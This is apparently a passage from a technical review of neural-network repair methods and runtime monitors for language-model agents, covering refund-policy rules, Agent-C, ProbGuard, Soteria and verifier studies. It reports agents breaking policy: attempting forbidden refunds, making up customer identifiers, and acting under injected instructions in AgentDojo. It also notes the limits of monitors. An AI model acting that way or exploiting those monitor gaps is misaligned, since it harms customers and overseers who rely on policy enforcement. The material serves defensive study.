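A table that stores the correct angles for the 200 images would meet every requirement except generalisation. Retraining on the original data plus the new images may generalise well, but it can change the network's behaviour on any input and can take days or weeks, and the original data may no longer exist. Fine-tuning, which continues the training on the new images only, takes less computation, but the network is more likely to lose accuracy on the original data.

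Most repair happens between releases because it takes too long to do while a car is moving. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) timed 16 methods. The fastest took 13 seconds on a small classifier of handwritten digits, long enough for a car at 90 km/h to travel 325 metres. The slowest took 323 hours on a larger network. Somebody also has to supply the correct outputs, which are seldom available during a run, and then check the changed network for regressions. Until the repaired model is ready, the system can only correct its inputs or switch to a fallback, unless engineers restore an older version that handled the problem conditions, such as rain, better.

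### Choosing images for retraining

HUDD, a method that *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) introduced, groups a network's errors by probable cause and then finds more images like them. For a network that outputs a number, such as a steering angle, *HUDD* (2022), a later paper on the tool, counts an output as an error if its loss is above a chosen threshold. The method works like this:

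1. For each image the network got wrong, the tool works backwards from the output and computes how much each internal value contributed to it. This gives one heatmap per layer.
2. It compares the heatmaps and merges the most similar images into clusters. As *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) explains, it does this separately for every layer and keeps the layer whose clusters are tightest.
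3. Engineers look at a few images from each cluster. One cluster might contain wet bends at night, and another a low sun.
4. The tool compares a large set of new, unlabelled images with the clusters and keeps only those that are close enough to one.
5. People label the images it kept.
6. The network trains again with these images included.

Suppose 300 of 10,000 new images show wet bends at night. A random sample of 500 would contain only about 15 of them, so most of the labelling would be spent on images of roads the network already handles. HUDD can save much of that work if similar heatmaps indicate the same cause.

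The third step doesn't affect the retraining, but it can reveal that changing something other than the network would work better. If the lane marking is barely visible in a cluster's images, adding a second camera at a different angle may help more than any amount of training.

### Searching over a few weights

Arachne changes only a small number of weights. It first finds weights that probably contribute to the errors, then searches for better values (*Arachne*, 2019).

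1. For each weight it considers, the tool computes two numbers on the failing inputs. The gradient is how fast the loss changes when the weight changes. The forward impact is how much the weight contributes to the output. According to *NeuRecover* (2022), a later tool of the same type, Arachne concentrates on weights connected to the final layer.
2. It keeps a weight unless another weight scores higher on both numbers. If weight A scores 0.9 and 0.2, B scores 0.6 and 0.7, and C scores 0.5 and 0.6, it drops C, because B beats it twice.
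3. It adds a sample of inputs that the network gets right.
4. It generates many candidate sets of values for the chosen weights, tests each on both groups of inputs, and uses the better candidates to produce new ones. The 2019 version uses an algorithm called particle swarm optimisation, and later versions use differential evolution.

The score that guides the search determines what kind of repair comes out. Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *REPTRAN*, a successor to Arachne, give each input 1 point if the candidate gets it right and 1/(1 + L) if not, where L is the loss. This partial credit rewards a candidate for getting closer to the right answer. The total is

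(average points on inputs that were right) + α × (average points on inputs that were wrong)

with α usually set to 10. Suppose there are 200 inputs of the first kind and 20 of the second. If a wrong answer earns 0.4 points on the second kind, correcting one adds 10 × 0.6/20 = 0.3 to the total. If a newly wrong answer earns 0.5 points, breaking one correct input costs 0.5/200 = 0.0025. The search would therefore accept more than 100 regressions in exchange for one repair. With α at 1, it would still accept more than ten.

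### Solving for a provable change

Sotoudeh and Thakur turn repair into a set of linear inequalities. They illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input x and one output. For inputs between 0 and 2, it computes

N(x) = −max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1)

Each max term is a hidden unit. The first is active above 0 and the second above 1, so the graph consists of one straight line from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 2. (A third unit matters only for negative inputs.)

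Suppose the output must be between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. The network outputs −0.5 at the first point and −1 at the second, so it is wrong at both.

Changing a weight in an ordinary network can change both a unit's output and the point at which the unit becomes active. For example, changing x − 1 to 2x − 1 doubles the slope, but it also makes the unit active at 0.5 instead of 1. Because of this second effect, finding the best change is NP-hard even for one layer. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore make two copies of the network. The first keeps the original weights and only determines which units are active. The repair changes only the second copy, which computes the output.

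1. Let a be the change in the weight on x in the first unit, b the change in the weight on x in the second, and c the change in the second unit's constant. Since the active units can't change, the outputs are

   N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5a

   N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

2. The requirements become −1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5a ≤ −0.8 and −0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c ≤ 0.
3. A standard solver finds the solution with the smallest |a| + |b| + |c|, which is a = 0.6, b ≈ 1.133 and c = 0.
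4. The repaired outputs are −0.5 − 0.3 = −0.8 and −1 − 0.9 + 1.7 = −0.2, both just within the limits.

The method can also repair a whole interval. Suppose the output must be between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. A straight line stays within these limits if both its ends do, so checking the ends of the two lines, at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, is enough. The solution is a = −0.2, with b and c at zero.

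| Input x | Original output | After repairing two points | After repairing the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.80 | −0.40 |
| 0.9 | −0.90 | −1.44 | −0.72 |
| 1.1 | −1.00 | −0.41 | −0.78 |
| 1.5 | −1.00 | −0.20 | −0.70 |
| 2.0 | −1.00 | 0.07 | −0.60 |

The proof for the third column covers only x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. The outputs at 0.9 and 1.1 also changed a lot, although the repair didn't require it, and the graph now jumps from −1.6 to −0.47 at x = 1. In a steering network, such a jump could give two nearly identical images very different angles. The proof for the last column covers all the infinitely many inputs from 0.5 to 1.5, but not x = 2.

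If the algorithm returns a repaired network, that network meets the requirement on every listed input, and no smaller change to the chosen layer of the second copy would do so. If it returns nothing, no change to that layer would work. The proof doesn't cover generalisation to other inputs, and it only partly covers locality, because a small change in the weights can still cause a large change in the output.

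Repairing infinitely many inputs also requires a piecewise-linear network, one whose graph consists of flat pieces. Finding these pieces is quick only along lines or, in medium-sized networks, across planes. For example, a line can run from a clear image of a digit to a foggy version of it, with increasing fog in between. The algorithm can guarantee the right answer for every amount of fog on that line, but this guarantee doesn't cover another digit image or fog of another shape, which would lie on a different line.

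REASSURE, one of the methods in You and colleagues' comparison, gives a stronger guarantee of locality. It adds a small patch network that acts only in the flat piece around the failing input. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRUNE*, use the same construction to make a network forget training examples. If k inequalities define the piece, each contributes 1 when it holds and 0 when it clearly fails, and the patch is switched by

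max(0, sum − k + 1)

In the small network, the piece from 1 to 2 is defined by two inequalities, x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 2. At x = 1.5 both hold, so the switch is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. At x = 0.5 only one holds, so the switch is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. The patch therefore changes the network's behaviour only on the piece and in a thin margin around it. But the pieces of a large network can be tiny, so a patch that fixes one rainy image may not fix the next.

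### Sixteen methods on five datasets

You et al. tested methods of all three kinds on image classifiers and presented their comparison at the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2026. Six of the methods adjust the whole model, usually through its training data. Eight adjust selected neurons or weights, and two adjust selected layers.

| Dataset | Images | Layers in the network | Accuracy before repair |
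|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 8 | 97.90% |
| UTKFace | Faces | 11 | 90.33% |
| CIFAR10 | Small photographs | 42 | 86.22% |
| CIFAR10S | The same kind of photographs, some without colour | 69 | 65.54% |
| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 classes | 249 | 71.70% |

The researchers ran each method three times on each dataset. They used separate images to make the repair, choose the best version and test it. Some of the original evaluations had used test images for the repair, which makes a method look better than it is.

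The repair rate is meant to show how many of the old model's errors the new model corrects. The negative flip rate measures regressions as the share of all test inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

You et al. give a formula for the repair rate that divides the number of repaired inputs by the number of all test inputs, but their results don't fit it. On MNIST, the old model was wrong on only 2.1% of the test images, so no method could score above 2.1% under this formula, but they report a score of over 70% for a method called Apricot.

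The published repair rates are shares of the old model's errors, as the MNIST results for INNER, a neuron-level method, show. INNER has a repair rate of 21.90% and a negative flip rate of 1.77% on a test set of 5,000 images, of which the old model got 105 wrong. If the repair rate is a share of those 105 errors, INNER corrected 23 of them and misclassified about 88 images that the old model had got right. Accuracy should then fall by 65/5,000, or 1.3 percentage points, which matches the reported relative fall of 1.34%. If the repair rate were a share of all 5,000 images, INNER would have corrected 1,095 errors, which is impossible because the old model made only 105.

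| What the methods change | Number of methods | Mean repair rate | Mean relative change in accuracy | Mean negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 6 | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Selected neurons | 8 | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |
| Selected layers | 2 | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |

Even the best group fixed only about one error in seven on average, and accuracy hardly changed. Of the 80 combinations of method and dataset, 17 produced no usable result, because the method didn't fit the network, the program failed, or accuracy fell by more than 10%. The results somewhat overstate how well the whole-model methods work, because all five cases where accuracy fell that far involved these methods, and the study gives no repair rates for those cases. The layer-level figures come from just two methods, one of which worked on only two datasets.

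In the remaining 63 combinations, only 11 fixed more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy. Ten of these 11 used whole-model methods.

A high repair rate alone can be misleading. On CIFAR10S, a method called Editable Training fixed 36.49% of the errors, or about 1,260 of the 10,000 test images. It also introduced errors on about 1,240 others, so accuracy barely changed. GenMuNN caused no regressions on four of the five datasets, but it fixed no errors on them. In general, the methods that changed the model more fixed more errors and caused more regressions.

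Repair also became harder as the networks grew. Apricot, which did well on MNIST, fixed 2.62% of the errors on CIFAR10S and ruined the ImageNet model. Arachne's repair rate on ImageNet was about 0.3%. You and colleagues recommend fine-tuning-based methods for large models because these still fixed some of the models' errors without lowering accuracy.

The researchers measured robustness by how often a small, deliberate change to an image turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Apricot reduced this rate by about 70% on MNIST but raised it slightly on the face images. HUDD, which gave some of the best gains in accuracy, reduced robustness on every dataset. You and colleagues suspect that HUDD fits the network too closely to a small number of failing images.

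The fairness tests compared the rates of true and false positives between groups, such as people of different races. Most repairs made little difference. INNER narrowed the gap on the face dataset by 34%, while 3M-DNN, one of the layer-level methods, widened it by 44%. No method was in the top group on every measure.

You et al. also tried combining the old and new models, for example by averaging their confidence in each answer. In the case they describe in detail, this reduced both the number of regressions and the damage to robustness and fairness, and accuracy stayed fairly high. However, the system then has to run both models on every input, which could be a problem in a car.

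Engineers can also repair a model to make it more robust or fair. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that repairs unfairness, sensitivity to deliberate changes in the input, and backdoors, which are hidden patterns that make a network give an attacker's chosen answer. The tool estimates how much each layer and neuron contributes to the unwanted behaviour and then searches for new values, typically reducing accuracy by less than 2%. In the paper's backdoor example, however, it finds the faulty neurons by comparing the network with a clean version, which an engineer may not have.

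### When customers accept no regressions

According to an interview study cited by You and colleagues, companies have two main reasons for not adopting these tools. Practitioners don't trust the published results, because each method was evaluated on different data and sometimes with a flawed procedure. They also fear that a repair will improve correctness but reduce robustness or fairness, or change behaviour that users are familiar with. For example, a doctor who has learned when to distrust a diagnostic system may not notice that an update has changed which cases it gets wrong. The comparison of 16 methods was meant to address the distrust of published results, and its findings largely justify the fear of side effects.

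The Japanese technology company Fujitsu has tested how far engineers can avoid regressions. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* that many customers expect an update to a trained model to behave like a fix to ordinary software. Some are satisfied if overall accuracy doesn't fall. Others want the updated model to correctly classify every image of the class under repair that the old model got right, which is much harder.

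The team worked with 10,186 images of cars and a network that sorted them into seven classes. They tried to repair errors on partly hidden cars in one experiment and errors on images of the front or back of a car in another. A third experiment repeated the front-and-back task after drift had made such images more common. Their tool, a simplified NeuRecover, selects weights that have a large effect on failing inputs but not on passing ones, then searches for new values much as Arachne does. They tried 66 settings and ran each ten times.

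For partly hidden cars, they kept overall accuracy from falling but could not eliminate regressions. They eliminated regressions for fronts and backs, with and without drift, but accuracy then improved only slightly. When they required no regressions on either the training or the test images, the tool typically repaired one image or none. Some settings avoided regressions by leaving the weights almost unchanged, which was not useful.

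The search checked each candidate on a sample of passing images, and doubling that sample from 500 to 1,000 led to more regressions, the opposite of what the team expected. This happened because the score adds the share of failing images repaired to α times the share of passing images kept. If there are 50 failing images and α is 6, one repair adds 1/50, or 0.02. A regression subtracts 6/500 = 0.012 with the smaller sample but only 6/1,000 = 0.006 with the larger one, so a single repair can outweigh three regressions. A team that enlarges its sample should therefore also raise α.

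A repaired model that shows no regressions on known images may still regress on new ones. If it shows none on 500 new images that the old model got right, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.6% on the regression rate. Nakagawa and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out regressions on unknown data, but see value in proving to a customer that the known problems are gone.

The score also treats every image as equally important, so the search favours errors that are easy to fix. For a lane-keeping car, a team would want to give more weight to a bend beside a drop than to a slightly uneven line on a wide, empty road.

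### Turning alarms into training data

A runtime monitor can supply the examples that a repair needs. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, tested this on a simulated delivery drone that has to avoid 1,024 other drones. One network controls the drone. A second network is its certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state and is supposed to prove that the drone never reaches an unsafe one. It has to meet three conditions:

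1. B is zero or more in every starting state.
2. B is negative in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B is zero or more, its rate of change plus B itself is at least zero. B may fall, but it has to fall more slowly as it approaches zero.

If all three conditions hold everywhere, B can never become negative, and the drone never reaches an unsafe state. A trained certificate usually violates some of them somewhere, so the researchers monitor the certificate along with the drone.

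The monitor reads the state every tenth of a second. If B goes from 0.50 to 0.47, its rate of change is −0.3 per second, and −0.3 + 0.50 = 0.20, which is fine. If it goes from 0.50 to 0.42, the sum is −0.8 + 0.50 = −0.30, so the monitor flags the state, even though B is still positive and the drone hasn't hit anything. A second version of the monitor estimates how soon the drone could reach an unsafe state or break a condition, and flags the current state if that estimate fails a chosen threshold.

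To repair the drone, the researchers simulated 1,000 two-minute flights and collected the flagged states. They then retrained both networks on these states, with a loss that grows whenever one of the three conditions fails. For comparison, they tried a simple monitor that flags a state only once it is unsafe.

| Monitor that supplied the data | States added | Time in safe states | Time when the third condition held |
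|---|---|---|---|
| None (before repair) | – | 93.99% | 45.38% |
| Unsafe states only | 878 | 96.61% | – |
| Unsafe states and certificate | 548 | 99.13% | 90.66% |
| Predictive, one choice of thresholds | 146 | 99.06% | 90.11% |

The certificate monitor cut the time in unsafe states from 6.01% to 0.87% and used fewer new examples than the simple monitor. This is probably because it flags the states where the drone starts to go wrong, while the simple monitor collects states in which it is too late to act.

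This kind of repair also needs no labels. The three conditions show what is wrong with a flagged state, so nobody has to work out the right command. An alarm from an error predictor such as SelfOracle doesn't include that information. A team retraining a steering network on such alarms would have to find the right angle for each image, and many of the images would come from false alarms. The team would also miss every failure for which the monitor raised no alarm.

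Yu and colleagues don't guarantee that a repaired controller is better than the old one, although they never saw one that was worse. The third condition still failed more than 9% of the time, so the certificate doesn't prove that the drone is safe. Yu and colleagues recommend the method for controllers that already stay safe at least 90% of the time. The method also requires running the system from many starting states, which for a car or a drone usually means using a simulator.

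### Transformers and language models

The networks in the study by You and colleagues have older designs than the transformer, which is the design of current language models and many image models. A transformer alternates between layers that combine information from different parts of the input and feed-forward layers that process each part separately. Earlier research suggests that the feed-forward layers store much of the model's knowledge.

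RepTran, Ishimoto and colleagues' tool, looks for faulty weights in a model's last feed-forward block. An engineer first chooses one type of error, such as images of one class that the model assigns to another. The tool scores each neuron in the block by how active it is on those errors and how much its variation differs between inputs the model classifies correctly and incorrectly. It multiplies the two scores Arachne gives each weight by the neuron's score, selects the 472 highest-scoring weights (0.01% of the block) and searches for new values for them.

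On a transformer that classifies images, RepTran fixed an average of 74.7% of the chosen errors across 18 test cases, while Arachne fixed 17.1%. RepTran also broke more of the correct predictions, 1.5% compared with 0.2% for Arachne. These repair rates are shares of one type of error, so they aren't comparable with the figures from You and colleagues.

RepTran's best result looks worse in counts than in percentages. The tool fixed 20 of the 21 test errors of the chosen type, but it caused errors on about 80 (0.9%) of the roughly 9,100 test images that the model had previously gotten right. This trade makes sense only if the 20 errors are far more serious than the 80 new ones, or if the change also happened to correct other errors. A score that compares shares instead of counts can be expected to produce such trades, as in the earlier example with 20 wrong inputs and 200 right ones.

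RepTran's advantage over Arachne also comes mostly from changing more weights. Arachne selected only 11 weights on average. When Ishimoto and colleagues let a modified Arachne select as many as RepTran did, the difference in repair rate was statistically significant in only one of eight comparisons.

They also tested PRoViT, which can repair the same block with a linear solver, as Sotoudeh and Thakur do, or by fine-tuning. The solver-only version found no answer within 30 minutes in five of the nine cases with 200 classes. The fine-tuning version was 84% faster than RepTran on average and had a 10% higher repair rate, but it broke 20% more correct predictions. Because fine-tuning is simple, a team should probably try it before more elaborate methods.

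Neither this study nor You and colleagues' comparison tested a language model. Ishimoto and colleagues expect their method to apply in principle, because language models also have feed-forward layers. They leave open whether changing only these layers would be effective in a model with billions of weights, and whether the search would finish in a practical amount of time.

Knowledge editing, a related technique from machine-learning research, changes a language model's answer about a single fact. The engineer supplies a prompt and the new answer. ROME, a well-known method, locates a feed-forward layer that matters for the fact, then adds a simple correction to that layer's weight matrix so that the internal pattern for the prompt's subject produces the new answer. MEND, another method, trains auxiliary networks that turn an ordinary fine-tuning step for the new answer into a more targeted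 change.

A knowledge edit should carry over to other wordings of the same prompt, while a model repair should carry over to new inputs with the same type of error. ROME also requires a fact with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the shop's return period is 14 days". A tendency to believe customers too readily doesn't have that form, so replacing one fact can't correct it. Fine-tuning on corrected conversations is a more natural approach, with the usual risk of regressions elsewhere.

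Language models can also help repair other neural networks by correcting their training programs. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and several specialised tools training programs with faults such as a wrong loss function or learning rate. GPT-4 found an average of 91% of the known faults and did 82% better at repair than the second-best tool. Trying random settings often worked better than the most advanced repair tool from software engineering research. GPT-4 is now an old model, so current ones may well do better. When the training program causes the errors, correcting it and retraining makes more sense than searching for better values for the trained weights.

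A shop may be able to repair its refund agent without changing the model's weights. If the agent receives a written policy with each conversation and that policy states the return period, the shop can change "30 days" to "14 days" in the text and reverse the change just as easily. The shop still has to test the result, because the agent may not follow the new text every time.

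## Monitoring and recovery for language-model agents

Engineers can also put a separate monitor around the refund agent, so that compliance with the shop's policy does not depend on the model alone.

Agents fail differently from steering networks because they plan. The refund agent looks up an order, questions the customer, applies the policy and pays. Each step can be acceptable even though the sequence breaks a rule. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from military planning. An agent obtains a protective medical marking for an evacuation flight, plans a route across the front line, mentions ammunition in the notes on the cargo list, and sends the aircraft across. Each call is allowed by itself, but together they put ammunition on an aircraft that displays a protected emblem.

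Some steps are also irreversible, such as a payment that has reached the customer's bank.

The agent is in one respect easier to monitor than the car, because it can change the shop's records only through a tool call, a structured request such as refund(order 23, 650). Ordinary software carries out the request, so a monitor can check each call before the software runs it. The order number and the amount are already in the call, so the monitor doesn't have to work them out from pixels. A refund can also be delayed for a second during the check, while a moving car often can't wait that long.

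### One rule and two traces

Suppose the shop's policy is "no refund above 500 without prior approval for the same order". As a monitor's rule, it has three parts:

- Trigger: the agent proposes a refund of amount a for order o.
- Condition: a is at most 500, or a clerk has already approved order o.
- Response: if the condition is false, block the call, tell the agent that order o has no approval, and ask a clerk to decide.

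In temporal logic the rule is G((refund(o, a) ∧ a > 500) → P approved(o)) for every order o, where P means "at some earlier step". Because P looks back, the monitor can reach a verdict as soon as the call arrives. Here it is on two traces from a customer with two orders:

| Step | Compliant trace | Violating trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent looks up order 23, price 650 | Agent looks up order 23, price 650 |
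| 2 | Clerk approves order 23 | Clerk approves order 17 |
| 3 | Agent proposes refund(23, 650) | Agent proposes refund(23, 650) |
| Verdict | Monitor allows the call | Monitor blocks the call |

To distinguish the two traces, the monitor has to store which order each approval was for. The last call is identical in both, so a monitor that examines only that call must either allow refunds above 500 and miss the violation, or block them and also stop the refund that the clerk approved. Recording only that a clerk approved something in this conversation doesn't help, since that is true of both traces.

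The rule would still allow two refunds of 400 for the same order, or a refund of 650 after a clerk had approved 550. A better rule would compare the total refunded on each order with the approved amount.

### AgentSpec and Agent-C

AgentSpec, a rule language that Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun presented in 2025, uses rules much like this one. Before each tool call, its monitor checks the relevant rules and blocks the call if it breaks one. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes such languages as mainly concerned with the current call. Some can store earlier events, but programmers must then write the code for each policy that depends on history.

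Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, has the order of calls built into its language. The refund rule would look roughly like this:

before(refund(o, a), a > 500, c: request_approval(o), output(c) = "approved")

Rules can also refer to the data behind the tools, for example to check that an order belongs to the customer who has logged in. Agent-C applies them while the model is still writing the call:

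1. It turns the text so far into a proposed tool call, which may be incomplete.
2. It looks up any data the rule needs.
3. A solver for logical formulas determines whether adding the call to the trace would break a rule.
4. If so, Agent-C goes back and has the model generate a different continuation, with a penalty on the one that failed.
5. It repeats this until the call complies or it reaches a retry limit.

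This fine-grained version needs the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Commercial providers don't release all of these, so Agent-C has their models generate the whole call again.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on retail and airline tasks from τ-bench. In one test, a customer demanded a PayPal refund for a credit card purchase. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy against this in its instructions but still tried to make the refund. With Agent-C, the model refused and passed the case to a human.

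Across the benchmarks, open-weight models had an average compliance score of 38% without a monitor, 74% with DynaGuard (a language model that judges another model's output), 82% with AgentSpec, and 100% with Agent-C. Agent-C also raised the share of tasks completed in compliance with the policy from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Even with perfect compliance, GPT-5 failed more than a quarter of its tasks. The figures for AgentSpec come from the developers of a competing tool, who may not have used it as effectively as possible.

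### Predicting a violation with ProbGuard

A rule that checks a single call can come too late if the trouble began several steps earlier. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a run will stay safe from its current state. An engineer defines the states with a few yes-or-no statements, and the tool counts how often the agent moved from each state to every other in recorded runs. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

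Suppose the refund agent reached the state "large refund requested, no approval" 20 times. In 12 cases it then asked a clerk, which counts as safe here. In the other eight it promised the customer the money, after which it asked a clerk in two cases and paid without approval in six. The estimated probability of staying safe is 2/8, or 25%, after a promise, and 12/20 + 8/20 × 0.25, or 70%, before one. If the monitor intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold θ of 0.5, it will act at the promise, before the agent has proposed a refund. ProbGuard can also apply a small correction to these estimates for moves that never occurred in the recordings.

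The main test used a simulated household agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt that included the violated rule and the evidence for the prediction.

| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
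| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most of the harm but also most of the work. Warning the agent preserved 80% of the original completions and cut unsafe runs by 65%. With the probabilities calculated in advance, ProbGuard added less than 50 milliseconds per decision. It used 12% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than AgentSpec because it ended doomed runs earlier.

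ProbGuard's results in a driving simulator are weaker than its headline figure of warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead. That figure comes from a threshold of 0.7, at which the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe test case. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across seven scenarios and was under a second in three of them. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also learned each model from only 30 runs, while a formal guarantee for the driving models would have required between 185 and 1,016. The Markov chain includes only what its yes-or-no statements cover. If customers who have already complained twice are more likely to get an improper refund, a chain that doesn't record complaints will underestimate the risk.

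### Verified plans with Soteria

Soteria checks the agent's plan before the agent calls any tool. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, describe the process:

1. A language model drafts formal rules from the written policy, along with a contract for each tool that sets out what the tool requires and what it guarantees. People then check and complete the drafts. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules.
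2. For each task, the agent writes a plan with branches, such as "if the price is above 500, request approval, and if the clerk refuses, tell the customer".
3. Dafny, an automated program verifier, checks every path through the plan. Each call must meet its contract, no path may get stuck, and every rule must hold. If one branch pays without approval, the agent receives an error message and tries again, up to eight times.
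4. During the run, a monitor checks each proposed call against the trace and blocks violations. The agent can depart from the plan, but it always sees the remaining steps.

The fourth step is necessary because a proof about the plan doesn't apply to an agent that ignores the plan. The plan also lets Soteria check for required actions, which a monitor can't produce by blocking calls. For example, if the shop requires a confirmation message after every refund, Soteria can reject a plan that omits the message and check at the end that the agent sent it.

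He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. This table shows the share of tasks that two of the models completed without breaking a rule, and the average cost in model usage. Toolathlon is a set of long tasks with files and other software.

| Tasks and model | No monitor | AgentSpec | Soteria | Cost per task, no monitor | Cost per task, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | $0.03 | $0.13 |
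| Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Retail, GPT-5.4-mini | 20.2% | 19.3% | 35.1% | $0.04 | $0.15 |
| Retail, Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.5% | 37.7% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
| Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

Soteria had no violations in any of these tests. But violations are scored with the same rules that its monitor enforces, so the result shows that the monitor works as designed, not that the rules capture the policy. While auditing the results, the researchers corrected errors in their rules and added missing ones.

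Soteria's advantage over AgentSpec is less certain than it appears in the table. When the researchers repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning attempts instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. On Toolathlon, Opus 4.6 without a monitor completed 30.2% of tasks if violations are ignored, compared with 18.6% for Soteria.

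Much of Opus 4.6's gain on retail tasks came from completing more of them, and had little to do with violations. Without a plan, it often collected all the information it needed and then handed the case to a human. Of the tasks that required a change to the records, it made the expected change in 57% without a plan and in all of them with Soteria.

Soteria has extra overhead on airline and retail tasks because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies. The runtime check itself takes almost no time compared with the model.

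| Design | What engineers supply | When it checks | What follows a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Rules about tool calls | Before each call | The monitor blocks the call |
| Agent-C | Rules about the order of calls and the data behind them | While the model writes a call | The model writes a different call |
| ProbGuard | A definition of "unsafe" and recorded runs | At every step | The monitor stops or warns the agent before the predicted violation |
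| Soteria | Rules, tool contracts and reusable parts of plans | Before the run and before each call | The monitor blocks the call and the agent consults its plan |

A simple monitor with a list of approved orders would be enough for the refund rule alone. Soteria's planning is more likely to be worthwhile when a task has many dependent steps.

### Blocking without safe success

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found in *The Verifier Tax* that an agent can remain unsafe even if a verifier blocks most of its bad proposals. They used the agent's own language model as the verifier, rather than a formal monitor, and separately instructed it to accept or reject each proposed action. The agent could revise a rejected action, but after three rejections in one turn the system carried out the agent's last proposal anyway.

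One study tested a verifier for language-model agents using two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 runs across 165 τ-bench tasks. On retail tasks with GPT-OSS-20B, the verifier caught 94.1% of non-compliant proposals. The table compares agents that had no verifier with agents whose verifier had the policy rules.

| Model and tasks | Success without verifier | Success without violations, no verifier | Success with verifier | Success without violations, with verifier |
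|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Most tasks failed with or without a verifier, and overall success never fell by more than 3.4 percentage points, so blocking does not explain the unfinished tasks. The main problem is that nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's successes still involved a violation. In retail, the audit found that the agent used made-up customer or order identifiers in 93.7% of its runs.

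That figure is hard to reconcile with a verifier that catches 94% of bad proposals, unless the audit counted violations that the verifier didn't recognise. Sah and colleagues do note that a verifier that only reads text cannot reliably determine whether an identifier came from the shop's records. They suggest using an ordinary program to reject any identifier that no earlier tool call returned. Agent-C and Soteria can express similar rules.

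The "tax" is the extra computation. Planning and verification together used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent.

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) caution that this finding rests on a single study and needs replication. They consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety in agents, but find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. Larger models may well recover better from a rejection than the two that Sah and colleagues tested. However, the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

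### Alarms on harmless runs

A monitor can also interrupt legitimate work. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues measured this without running an agent, by replaying recorded runs from AgentDojo through MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Their five general rules required approval before an agent deleted things, switched off protections, moved money, sent data out or changed device settings.

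In runs by GPT-4o, at least one rule fired in 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). With so few harmless runs, the true false-alarm rate could be from 22% to 38%. If one run in 100 contained a successful attack, only about 2% of the alarms would come from successful attacks.

These rules have the same form as the refund rule, but AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals because the user gives only one instruction, at the start. The condition "approved earlier" is therefore always false, and the monitor flags every action of a risky type. In the banking tasks, where moving money is normal, it flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

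A live system might do much better than the replay, in which a blocked agent can't ask for approval and continue. The false-alarm rate therefore measures how often the monitor would interrupt, not how many tasks would fail.

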